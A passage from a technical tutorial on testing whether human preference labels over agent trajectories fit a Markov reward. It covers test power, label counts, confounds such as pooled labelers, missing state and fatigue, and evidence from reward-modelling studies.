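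A test can refute the Markov assumption with far fewer comparisons; in the umbrella example, two error-free answers are enough. But tens of thousands of comparisons that are good for learning a reward may have no power to test the Markov assumption. Suppose the tester produces all 49,500 comparisons by changing one step at a time in a single background trajectory. They involve 991 trajectories in one group, and the effective dimension is 990, so T − c − d is zero. Every labeler with a trajectory utility then passes, even one who cares only about history. The 990 comparisons for known probabilities are an even weaker test, because their difference vectors are linearly independent, so even a labeler who tosses a coin passes.

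The background never varies, so the tester can't learn whether the preference at one step depends on the others. To fix this, the tester can repeat just 100 of the comparisons with different earlier steps. Each repeat has the same difference vector as the original, so it adds a dependency between just two comparisons, as in a swap quadruple. In many environments, though, the tester can't freely change the earlier steps. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume trajectories can be constructed at will and don't account for the effort of generating them.

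### Power indices

Economists face the same problem when purchases turn out to be consistent with utility maximization. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that such a result could mean that the theory succeeded or that almost any purchases would have passed the test.

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed the standard measure of power, which is the probability that a consumer who spends the whole budget at random would fail the test. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) points out that this probability is zero for two budget lines that don't cross, because no choices from them can contradict each other. Likewise, trajectory comparisons that are linearly independent can't contradict each other.

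Andreoni and colleagues also computed the index for two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and random choices violated utility maximization in 75% of simulations. In the other, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and random choices violated utility maximization in 91% of simulations. Among the real participants, 9% violated it in the first experiment and 44% in the second.

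Reinhard Selten's *measure of predictive success* is the share of real people who pass minus the share of random choices that pass. The division experiment scores 91% − 25% = 66 percentage points, and the gambling experiment scores 56% − 9% = 47. A score near zero means the theory does no better than chance. Beatty and Crawford applied Selten's measure to household purchases and found that it can radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

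The measure applies directly to trajectory comparisons, although no study seems to have used it for them. Suppose 50 people each answer the four questions of a swap quadruple, and 45 give answers that fit a Markov reward. Random answers fit one a quarter of the time, so the score is 90% − 25% = 65 percentage points. If the same people had answered four linearly independent questions, any answers would have fit, so the score would be 100% − 100% = 0.

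The tester can sometimes bound the index without a simulation. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, gives algebraic lower bounds for consumer data. Andreoni and colleagues explain that the bound uses sets of comparisons that are independent of each other. The same idea works for trajectories. If a dataset contains k swap quadruples that share no comparisons, random labels pass or fail each one independently, so they pass all k with probability at most (1/4)ᵏ. With three quadruples, random labels fail the test at least 98% of the time, whatever else the dataset contains.

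### Why random labels flatter the test

Real labelers don't answer at random, so a test that catches 98% of random labelers may still miss most labelers whose preferences depend on history. A labeler whose preferences depend mildly on history agrees with some Markov reward on nearly every pair, and disagrees only where two options are almost equally good.

The difference can be large. Suppose the first part of each trajectory in a swap quadruple slightly changes the value of the second. One second part's advantage over the other is y after one first part and y − 0.1 after the other. Similarly, one first part's advantage over the other is x before one second part and x − 0.1 before the other. If x and y vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, each of these two preferences reverses in 5% of quadruples, so about 10% of quadruples contain a conflict, compared with 75% for random labels.

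Two quadruples are enough to catch 94% of random labelers. The tester needs 16 to catch the mildly history-dependent labeler 80% of the time, assuming that labeler makes no errors. On average, the best Markov reward conflicts with fewer than two of the 64 comparisons in those 16 quadruples. A labeler who errs on 10% of comparisons would make about six errors, so with only one label per comparison, the tester couldn't distinguish dependence on history from labeling errors.

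The tester should therefore calculate power for a stated alternative, which is a specific kind and amount of history dependence:

1. Fit a Markov reward to the real labels.
2. Add a history-dependent term of known size, such as 0.5 whenever the robot packs exactly one umbrella.
3. Generate artificial labels from this utility with a choice rule, using the same pairs and the same number of labels per pair.
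4. Run the whole test, including its error threshold, on 1,000 such datasets. The share of rejections is the power.
5. Repeat with larger and smaller terms.

*Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) applies a similar approach to purchases. Consumers allocate only a fraction of their spending at random, and varying that fraction gives a power curve instead of a single number. For trajectories, the curve shows how large the umbrella term must be before the test usually detects it. If the power is 95% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.1, a pass is good evidence against a term of 0.5 and almost no evidence against a term of 0.1. A pass may not be evidence against other kinds of history dependence, such as a preference for variety.

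If many people answered the same questions, their answers can provide a more realistic alternative to uniformly random choices. Andreoni and colleagues build artificial consumers by drawing each choice from those that real participants made on that budget. In their example with two budgets and two people, these consumers produce violations 25% of the time, compared with about 12% for uniformly random choices. In another example with the same budgets, they produce none, because no combination of the participants' choices could conflict.

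For trajectories, the same procedure builds an artificial labeler by drawing each label from a random person who answered that question. This can exaggerate the test's power when people have different tastes. Suppose half of the labelers always want the robot to cross the carpet and the other half always want it to cross the tiles. Each person's choices fit a Markov reward, but an artificial labeler with answers from both groups often fits none. To reduce this problem, Andreoni and colleagues draw more often from people whose other choices are similar.

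### How many labels each question needs

Once the tester has chosen a conflict to test, such as "ab over aa" and "ba over bb", the number of labels needed depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose both expected answers have the same true probability p, labels are independent, and the tester uses the Bradley-Terry test of whether the two log-odds sum to zero. The sum is then 2L, where L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and its standard error with k labels per question is √(2/(kp(1 − p))).

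A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the estimated sum is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To do so 80% of the time, the true sum has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for k gives

k = 2.8² / (2p(1 − p)L²).

The table gives the approximate number of labels for each of the two questions. The last column uses the 5% level divided by 100, for a tester who checks 100 quadruples at once.

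| True probability of each expected answer | Labels per question, one conflict | Labels per question, 100 quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 237 |
| 0.55 | 394 | 938 |

When preferences are close to evenly split, halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of labels needed. A tester who suspects only a slight reversal should plan for hundreds of labels per question, preferably from different people. If each person gives ten answers and the correlation between them is 0.3, the number of labels needed rises from 26 to about 96.

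The test also needs more labels under weaker assumptions about noise. If noise may vary between questions, both majorities have to be significant on their own. That takes about 50 labels per question at p = 0.7 and a little over 200 at p = 0.6, roughly twice as many as under Bradley-Terry.

The number of labels needed also depends on which trajectories are compared. In the table's second row, the interaction between the two actions shifts the log-odds by 1.69 in total, and neither action is better overall. If the interaction is the same but b is better than a in s1 by an extra 2 units of return, the probability of "ab over aa" rises to 0.95 and that of "ba over bb" falls to 0.24. Most people then prefer b in s1 either way, so a test that looks only for reversed majorities would miss the interaction. The Bradley-Terry test can still detect it, but needs about 68 labels per question instead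 of 26, because log-odds are harder to estimate when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

Drago and colleagues find the same effect when they estimate a reward from noisy labels. Their bound on the number of labels needed grows with 1/V², where V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the comparisons, and p(1 − p) shrinks as preferences become more one-sided. If people answer even one comparison the same way 90% of the time, the bound can be almost eight times as high as it would be if every comparison were evenly split. They suggest this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, since one would expect clear preferences to be more informative. Makur and Singh likewise prove their guarantees for the utility test only when every choice probability stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

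A tester should therefore build swap quadruples from parts that people value about equally. A small pilot can identify them. In the doorway example, the tester could ask a few people to compare several pairs of floors after one of the western paths, keep the pair on which their answers split most evenly, and then collect new labels for all four questions.

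## What else can make the test fail

Even with enough labels on well-chosen comparisons, the test can reject for reasons unrelated to history, each of which needs a different check. The labels may come from people with different rewards, or the labeler may have seen something missing from the recorded state. People may also judge how a clip would continue instead of what it contains, or change their standards partway through the study.

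### Labelers with different rewards

Most preference datasets pool labels from many people. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* does this too and calls the assumption behind it "convenient-but-flawed".

The best-known problem with pooling people's comparisons is the majority cycle. Suppose a robot can bring tea, coffee or juice. One person ranks them in that order, a second ranks them coffee, juice, tea, and a third ranks them juice, tea, coffee. A Markov reward fits each person's ranking, but two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea. The utility test can detect this cycle because no trajectory utility reproduces it.

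Pooling can also produce a conflict without a cycle, and this is harder to tell apart from history dependence. Take the earlier trajectories that combine a western route (P, Q or R) with an eastern route (X, Y or Z). Suppose three people care only about the eastern route, and the tester asks each of them three questions.

| Question | Ranks Z, Y, X | Ranks X, Z, Y | Ranks Y, X, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
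| PY or QX? | PY | QX | PY |
| QZ or RY? | QZ | QZ | RY |
| RX or PZ? | PZ | RX | RX |

The majority chooses PY, QZ and RX. These three answers violate double cancellation, so no Markov reward fits them, even though each person's own answers fit some Markov reward. The majority's answers still pass the utility test, because each of the six trajectories appears in only one question and so can't be part of a cycle.

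Pooling can produce only a limited amount of conflict. If a certificate contains m comparisons with equal weights, a person with a Markov reward who makes no errors gives at most m − 1 of the expected answers. The average share of expected answers therefore can't exceed (m − 1)/m, however mixed the population. This limit is two thirds for the three questions above and three quarters for the five-room example. It still holds if people make errors, as long as each person has a symmetric choice rule.

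For two conflicting comparisons from a swap quadruple, the limit is one half, so pooling alone can't produce a majority for both expected answers as long as the same people, or random samples from the same population, answer both questions. If the day shift answers one question and the night shift answers the other, pooling can produce both majorities.

Pooling also distorts percentages. In the one-state environment, suppose everyone follows the Bradley-Terry rule, but half the people value a at 4 more than b and the other half are indifferent. Then 98% of the first group and 50% of the second prefer aab to abb, so the pooled share is 74%. For aab over bbb, where the difference in return is twice as large, the pooled share is only 75%. A single Bradley-Terry reward that gives 74% for the first comparison must give 89% for the second, so with enough labels the additivity test would fail. Repeating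 the test with other choice rules would show that the conflict depends on Bradley-Terry.

The most direct check is to test each person separately. The dataset in *Models of human preference* has 1,812 labels from 50 people, or about 36 each, and its reward is a weighted sum of six features. Cover's formula gives random labels about a 1 in 90,000 chance of passing if the 36 difference vectors are in general position. One person's labels are enough for a demanding test of rewards built from those six features, but far too few to test a full reward table with 100 grid cells and four actions.

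If each person gives too few labels to be tested separately, the tester can test groups of people instead. The tester can group people by something known in advance, such as where they live, or by their answers to half of the questions, keeping the other half for the test. Smaller datasets are easier to fit, so the tester should compare the result with random groups of the same sizes. Suppose fitting a Markov reward requires at least 40 reversals for the whole dataset but only 9 and 8 for the two groups, a total of 17. If random groups need about 36 in total, differences between the groups explain most of the misfit, but if random groups also need about 17, the drop from 40 comes from the smaller datasets and not from how people were grouped.

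For a specific certificate, the tester can ask each person all the questions and count how many expected answers they give. In the example with the eastern routes, every person gives exactly two out of three. If everyone instead had the same history-dependent utility and gave each expected answer independently with probability two thirds, about 30% of people would give all three and 4% would give none.

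### Something missing from the recorded state

Labelers usually watch video, which shows more than the recorded state contains. Suppose a household robot records only its position, and a child sometimes walks into the kitchen. The labeler prefers the fast route when the kitchen is empty and the slow route when the child is there. If the child appears mostly in clips where the robot came from the garden, the labeler's preference between routes will seem to depend on where the robot was earlier.

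To check for this, the tester can show people two clips with identical recorded trajectories but different video. If people consistently prefer one of them, the record omits something that matters to them. A history-dependent reward can't fix this, because it is computed from the record and so assigns both clips the same value. The tester has to record the missing variable instead.

The robot with muddy wheels is a harder case because its earlier positions reveal whether its wheels are muddy. A history-dependent reward over positions would therefore also fit the labels, without adding the mud to the state. To check whether the mud causes the reversal, the tester can have the simulator clean the wheels at the doorway and then ask the same questions. If the reversal disappears, the labeler cares about the wheels' current condition rather than the path. If it persists, something else about the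 path matters.

#### When the missing variable is time

Sometimes the test fails only because the step number is missing from the state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

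| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

There is only one state, so this is the earlier case of a labeler who wants one action first and another second, which no fixed reward fits at any discount. The labeler prefers playing once to always working, and these differ only at the first step, so playing would need a higher reward than working. But the labeler also prefers playing once to playing twice, and these differ only at the second step, so working would need a higher reward than playing.

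Two comparisons of two-step clips are enough to find this conflict, so a tester doesn't need endless plans. "Play, work" is worth 0.77, more than "play, play" at 0.75 or "work, work" at 0.57.

A time-varying reward fits all of these preferences. It gives play 0.5 and work 0.3 at the first step, then play 0.25 and work 0.27 at the second, and play's reward falls further below work's after that. These rewards don't depend on what the agent did before. The labels fail the test for fixed rewards but pass the test for time-varying rewards, so they are no evidence for history dependence.

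Pitis calls the reward non-Markovian because the original state doesn't contain enough information to compute it. An agent that treats every day as the first will plan to play today and work from tomorrow, then make the same plan the next day, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proposes adding one number per goal to the state. Each number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by that goal's discount at every step. After one step the numbers are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, which makes work the better choice from then on.

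In this example, the added numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows discounts that depend on the state and action. These numbers then depend on what the agent has done, so a time-varying reward may fail as well.

Pitis proves that no method of combining goals can meet three conditions for all goals with different discounts. The combined preferences must satisfy the axioms for gambles, rank future plans the same way before and after each step, and be indifferent between two options whenever every separate goal is. If the discounts are equal, a Markov reward can represent the combination.

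The goals may also belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot and differ in patience. Testing each person separately distinguishes this case from one person with several goals. If the couple's labels fail only when pooled, each person has a fixed reward and their own discount. A single person who weighs work and play as above fails the test for fixed rewards even when tested individually.

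### Judging what happens after the clip

A clip often ends before showing the consequences of the agent's actions. *Models of human preference* describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it contains no damage, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

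Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people judge such clips by the *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value V that the person expects to follow from its last state. This value depends on the person's beliefs. In the paper's example, a robot is looking for a treasure, and each step has a small negative reward. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end may prefer the longer clip. Someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right may prefer the shorter one, even though both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

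#### Turning an end-state value into rewards

A labeler who adds a value for the last state may still fit a Markov reward. As in the earlier construction of a history-dependent reward, each step can earn the change in value that it brings about:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. For a clip that starts in s₀, these changes sum to the value of the last state minus V(s₀). Without discounting, the return under r′ therefore equals the bootstrapped return minus V(s₀). If both clips start in the same state, V(s₀) is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, so r′ fits the labels. If the environment has no randomness, the state and action determine the next state, and an ordinary table of state-action rewards is enough. With a discount, the same method works for clips of equal length once the tester rescales V to offset the discounting.

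The narrower test can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes opens and sometimes sticks. Two one-step clips show the same state and action, but the door opens in only one. A reward that depends only on state and action gives both clips the same value, so it can't fit a preference for the open door, but a reward that also depends on the next state can.

Different starting states cause another kind of failure. Suppose a robot always circles through the hall, the kitchen and the charging room in that order. Two clips each show one full circuit, one beginning and ending in the charging room and the other in the kitchen. Both contain the same three transitions, so any fixed reward gives them equal undiscounted returns, even if it depends on the next state. A labeler who wants the robot to end up at its charger will prefer the first clip.

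A time-varying reward can fit a preference about where clips end if the clips have equal length, because it can add the value of the last state to the last step's reward. The tester can also add one column per state to the linear program, equal to 1 if the clip ends in that state and 0 otherwise. The program stays linear, with the end-state values as new unknowns. If adding these columns removes the misfit, a preference about where clips end is enough to explain it.

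A simpler check is to compare clips that share both their first and last states. The end-state values then cancel, so they can't explain any remaining conflict. They can't explain a conflict in swap quadruples either, even when the second parts end in different states, because each second part's end-state value adds the same amount whichever first part precedes it.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the effect of shared end states in a simulation. Two artificial labelers had the same reward, for a robot reaching one corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one compared clips as if the robot could pass through walls and emerge on the other side. A model that estimated both rewards and end-state values recovered the shared reward from either labeler's choices. With three-step clips that ended in different states, the model needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale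 from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the labelers gave more weight to end-state values, and faster when the clips ended in the same state.

#### Why regret is already a sum

People may instead judge a clip by its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible decisions. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The regret of a clip is

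[V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + …

with one term for each step. Each term is the negative of the action's *advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which depends only on the current state and action. Choosing the clip with less regret is therefore the same as choosing the one with the higher sum of advantages. The labels may contradict the labeler's own reward, but the advantage is itself a Markov reward that fits them. Discounting each term doesn't change this.

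Comparisons based on regret can still fail a test that uses too few features. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away, so each has a return of −2. A step towards the goal has no regret, but a step away has a regret of 2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it, so the clips have regrets of 0 and 4.

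If the tester's only feature is the number of steps, no reward fits a preference for the first clip. A full table of state-action rewards passes the test by giving each step away from the goal a reward of −2, but this isn't the reward the labeler started with. So if labelers judge by regret, a pass doesn't mean that the fitted reward describes their goal in a way that would carry over to another environment.

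#### What people do in experiments

*Models of human preference* tested these ideas with participants recruited online. The participants first learned the rewards for a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by $1 or $2 per step. The participants then compared pairs of short clips, and the researchers excluded anyone who had misunderstood the task.

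On held-out labels, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to a person's answer was about 57% with regret and 54% with summed reward, a modest improvement. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more from start to end (p < 0.0001).

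These results show that people don't just add up the rewards they have learned. Another Markov reward might still fit the labels, because the researchers tested only the rewards they had taught, adjusting just their overall scale. Since the van's moves had no random outcomes, a labeler who judged by regret would pass the full-table test.

How people judge also depends on how the tester asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge by either summed reward or regret. They used three methods:

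- They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. This moved people's choices towards the displayed quantity in both cases (p < 0.01), with about 40 people in each group.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked for both (p < 0.01), with ten people in each group.
- They changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards summed reward (p < 0.05). "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. Each group had nine people.

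In another experiment, the van could enter tunnels that led to random places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the outcome and where the van ended up. The wording instead moved choices significantly towards regret.

A tester should use the same wording for every comparison, because if half of a swap quadruple uses one wording and half uses another, a reversal may come from the wording. Asking the same four questions under both wordings can reveal this, but the effects of wording were small, so the check needs many labels.

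#### Beliefs about the agent

Using regret assumes that the labeler imagines an agent that acts optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people imagine an agent with particular abilities and weaknesses. For example, driving close to a cliff saves time for a perfect driver but is a bad idea for one who might slip.

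One experiment tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car and three groups of 46 people. The first group watched the car drive safely, the second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is more likely to be the more cautious one, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw neither video.

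The test can fail if different labelers hold different beliefs, or if one labeler's beliefs change during labeling. A single labeler with fixed beliefs doesn't cause a misfit, because the advantage of each action under the policy the labeler imagines still depends only on the state and action, so the sum of these advantages is still a Markov return.

### Order, fatigue and drift

Even when the sides are random, the tester may want to check whether people habitually choose the left clip by repeating some pairs with the sides swapped. Someone who chooses the same side both times has chosen a different clip each time. If the side has no effect, these contradictory answers are equally likely to be left twice or right twice. Suppose that 30 repeated pairs get contradictory answers, 24 with the left side chosen twice and 6 with the right. If the side had no effect, the probability of a split at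 least that uneven in favour of the left would be about 0.0007.

The tester can then correct for the habit. Suppose 80% of people choose a clip when it is on the left and 50% choose it when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. If the left side adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and the right side subtracts the same amount, the average of 0.69 measures the preference for the clip itself, which corresponds to 67% of people choosing it. The same method works for clips shown one after the other, where people may favour the one they saw last.

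*Fatigue* makes people guess more often as a session goes on, which can cause a false rejection even if they don't favor either side. In the umbrella example, suppose a Markov reward makes b better than a in s1, so that rested labelers choose ab over aa 90% of the time and ba over bb 10% of the time. The tester asks the first question early. By the second question, people guess on half of their answers, so the share choosing ba over bb rises from 10% to 30%.

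With 50 labels per question, we would expect 45 and 15 answers supporting the conflict, for a total of 60 out of 100. A test that assumes a shared symmetric choice rule rejects at that total (p = 0.028), but the weaker test, which requires a majority on both questions, does not. Randomizing the question order for each person solves the problem. If half the people answer each question while tired, the expected shares become 80% and 20%, which sum to 1 as a Markov reward requires.

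Tired people may also switch to an easier way of judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this kind of strain explains one of their null results. They taught people to calculate regret in the delivery game, then asked them to compare clips from a new game. The training did not measurably change how well people's choices agreed with regret. Training in summed reward, which is easier to calculate, did carry over to the new game. People trained in regret also reported more difficulty staying focused. However, untrained people's choices already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for the training to help.

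*Drift* is a change in what people prefer over the course of a study. For example, a labeler may like the tiles until a later clip reveals how noisy they are. If the tester asks about the tiles after the paved path on Monday and after the muddy path on Friday, the answers may reverse even though the labeler makes no errors and never cares about the path. Asking both questions on both days separates the two explanations:

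| Question | If preferences drift: Monday, Friday | If they depend on the path: Monday, Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet or tiles after the paved path? | Tiles, carpet | Tiles, tiles |
| Carpet or tiles after the muddy path? | Tiles, carpet | Carpet, carpet |

Repeated questions can also reveal drift without a swap quadruple. If people make errors at a constant rate and have forgotten their first answer, their two answers should disagree equally often whether the repeat comes an hour or a week later. If 18% of repeated answers disagree with the first after an hour and 30% after a week, people's preferences or error rates have probably changed. A tester who uses only the week-long gap will then overestimate the error rate within a single session, which makes the test less likely to reject.

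If the dataset already exists, the tester can split the labels by date and find the fewest reversals each half needs. As with groups of labelers, the tester should compare these counts with the counts for random halves, because any half is easier to fit than the whole. If the early and late halves need far fewer reversals than random halves, drift is a likely cause. But the tester should also check whether the two halves differ in who labeled them or which agents produced the clips.

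Some studies may cause drift on purpose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers the agent's current behaviour between rounds of training, so that their beliefs about its abilities stay up to date. This may make the labels more useful for training, but the same person can then judge the same pair differently in different rounds. The tester should check that the conflict also appears within a single round before concluding that preferences depend on history.

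## When to adopt a history-dependent reward model

A history-dependent reward can fit any strict preferences that contain no cycle, so a good fit to the labels is no reason to adopt one. It also takes far more comparisons to estimate than a Markov reward does, and the agent needs memory to act on it. The case for adopting one is stronger when people's judgments depend heavily on history and when the richer model would change what the agent does.

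### How far people judge by history

One reason to expect history dependence is the *peak-end rule*, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied in people's memories of pleasant and painful episodes. Under this rule, people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and give little weight to its length (*duration neglect*). *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists the rule among the biases that could make a person's judgment of a trajectory depend on earlier events.

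In the best-known demonstration, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and a longer one. The longer trial ended with extra time in slightly warmer but still unpleasant water, and most people chose to repeat the longer trial. A Markov reward function can fit this choice by giving the warmer water a positive reward. It can't fit their preferences if the same people would rather skip the warmer water when it comes alone, because that would require the same reward to be negative.

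A test that looks for preference reversals can also miss judging by peaks. Suppose a labeler judges each clip by its most annoying moment, rated from 0 to 10. In a swap quadruple, the first part peaks at 8 or 2, and the second part peaks at 6 or 2. If the first part peaks at 8, the labeler is indifferent between the second parts, because the worst moment is 8 either way. If it peaks at 2, the labeler prefers the milder second part. No preference reverses, so only a test that uses ties or choice probabilities can detect the conflict.

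These effects may be weaker in reward learning. People in the cold-water experiment experienced the episodes themselves and then relied on memory, whereas Christiano and colleagues' labelers judged short clips right after watching them.

An experiment on luck is closer in design to a swap quadruple. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) asked people to choose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group made only this choice. People in the other two groups first faced a 75% chance of elimination. In one of these groups, each person picked one of eight squares, six of which lost. In the other, each person picked six of eight squares in turn, and only one of the eight lost.

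| Before the choice | People who reached the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences were not statistically significant (χ² = 0.67). Some theories predicted that survivors would gamble more and others that they would gamble less, but two such effects are unlikely to have cancelled out, because only four of the 144 people mentioned the past when they explained their choice.

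The experiment is too small to establish that surviving a risk has no effect on gambling. The 95% interval from these counts runs from about 23 percentage points less gambling to 11 points more. The experiment also tests only one kind of history. The earlier risk didn't change the value of the £8 or the gamble, whereas fetching a key lets a robot do more at a locked door.

Cubitt and colleagues discuss field evidence from the game show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their earlier luck. However, lucky and unlucky contestants had different prizes left and received different offers, so they never faced the same choice after different histories.

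### What history-dependent models have gained

None of these experiments involved an agent's trajectories, so studies of reward models are more direct evidence. Early and colleagues trained reward models on five simulated tasks. A program supplied the labels, and each label was the return of a single trajectory, not a comparison. In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a plane and its state contains only its position. It earns rewards in a treasure zone under these rules:

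- *Timer*: the zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps, then earns 1 per step.
- *Moving*: the zone slides left and right at a constant speed.
- *Key*: the zone earns nothing until the agent has collected a key elsewhere.
- *Charger*: the zone earns more if the agent has spent longer in a charging area.

On the key task, the Markov model's predictions of the return had a mean squared error of 7.8. Three models with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, had errors of 0.4 to 0.5. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best of the three did as badly as the Markov model did with clean labels.

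The design of the tasks guaranteed that the Markov model would do worse than the LSTM, because it couldn't tell from the agent's position whether the agent had the key. The Markov model also had less capacity than the LSTM. A Markov reward would fit Timer and Moving if the state included a clock, Key if it included a yes-or-no flag for having the key, and Charger if it included a running total. The results show that a model with memory can recover missing information from labels, but not that people's judgments require such a model.

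Early and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when they trained on the true, history-dependent reward but saw only the environment's state. If the reward depends on whether an agent holds a key, the agent needs that information to act on the reward. The researchers therefore gave their agents the reward model's memory as part of the state.

#### Human labels

For *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labeled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. Their model scores each clip with a weighted sum of per-step rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and predicts choices from the scores with the Bradley-Terry rule. Each reward may depend on all the steps so far, and its weight may depend on the whole clip. They compared this model with a Markov baseline, an ordinary neural network that received only the current state and action, and with a third model that used an LSTM.

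They trained an agent on each learned reward and measured its performance on the benchmark's own task. Scores in the first two rows of the table are relative to an expert's, while those in the last row are success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markov | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot manipulation | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

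The transformer did much better than the Markov model in the mazes, but history may not be the reason. The LSTM also had access to history, but it scored only 4 points higher than the Markov model in the mazes and 4 points lower on manipulation. The models differ in both architecture and inputs, so we can't tell from the scores which difference caused the gap. The transformer also performed well when a script generated the labels from a Markov reward, which has no history dependence. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that historical information helped it produce a reward that is easier for an agent to learn from.

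Other results are more favourable to history dependence. On some of the easier tasks, the Markov model led to better agents with scripted labels than with human ones. The human labels also often disagreed with the script. In one maze example, the person considered which way a simulated ant was moving, which the script ignored. But the script used the benchmark's reward, so the disagreement shows only that people didn't judge by that reward. Another Markov reward can account for the ant's direction if the state includes its velocity.

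The most persuasive example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in one jump, which an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn. The robot's pose doesn't show how many rotations it has completed, so the reward needs some memory, though adding a rotation counter to the state might have been enough.

The agents in these experiments also didn't maximize the score that the model uses to predict preferences. They received the rewards without the weights, and their policies depended only on the current state. Suppose one clip has rewards of 4 and 1 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and another has rewards of 2 and 2 with equal weights. The model predicts that people will prefer the second clip, because its weighted score is 2 and the first clip's is 1.6. But an agent receives more total reward from the first clip, 5 rather than 4. So a model can predict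 people's judgments well and still give the agent the wrong objective.

#### Labels from an automaton

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labeler with a *finite automaton*, which is a list of the stages of a task with rules for moving between them. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent needs a key to open a chest, and it needs a sword from the chest and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. Each trajectory is scored by how many stages it completes and how close it ends to the next goal, and the one with the higher score is labeled as preferred.

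The learned reward depends on the state, the action and the current stage of the automaton, so it is Markov if the state includes the stage. Agents trained on it often learned faster than agents trained on hand-written rewards or rewards defined directly by the automaton. The main experiments don't measure how much the stage helps, because they include no reward model trained on the same labels without the stage as an input.

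A complicated task may need little memory. In one simulation, a warehouse robot has to fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it, and a six-state automaton is enough to track its progress. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that such automata can be hard to construct for large environments.

### Deciding in five steps

A tester who finds a conflict with the Markov assumption can work through five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort, and stop when a result gives no reason to continue. The example below and its numbers are invented.

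A robot's recorded state is its position. It can reach a junction by three corridors. If it takes the north or south corridor, it picks up a key, and the two keys are identical. The plain corridor has no key. From the junction, the robot either goes to a locked door and tries the handle, or goes to its charger. Each corridor and each route from the junction takes four steps. The recorded positions and actions are the same whether or not the door opens.

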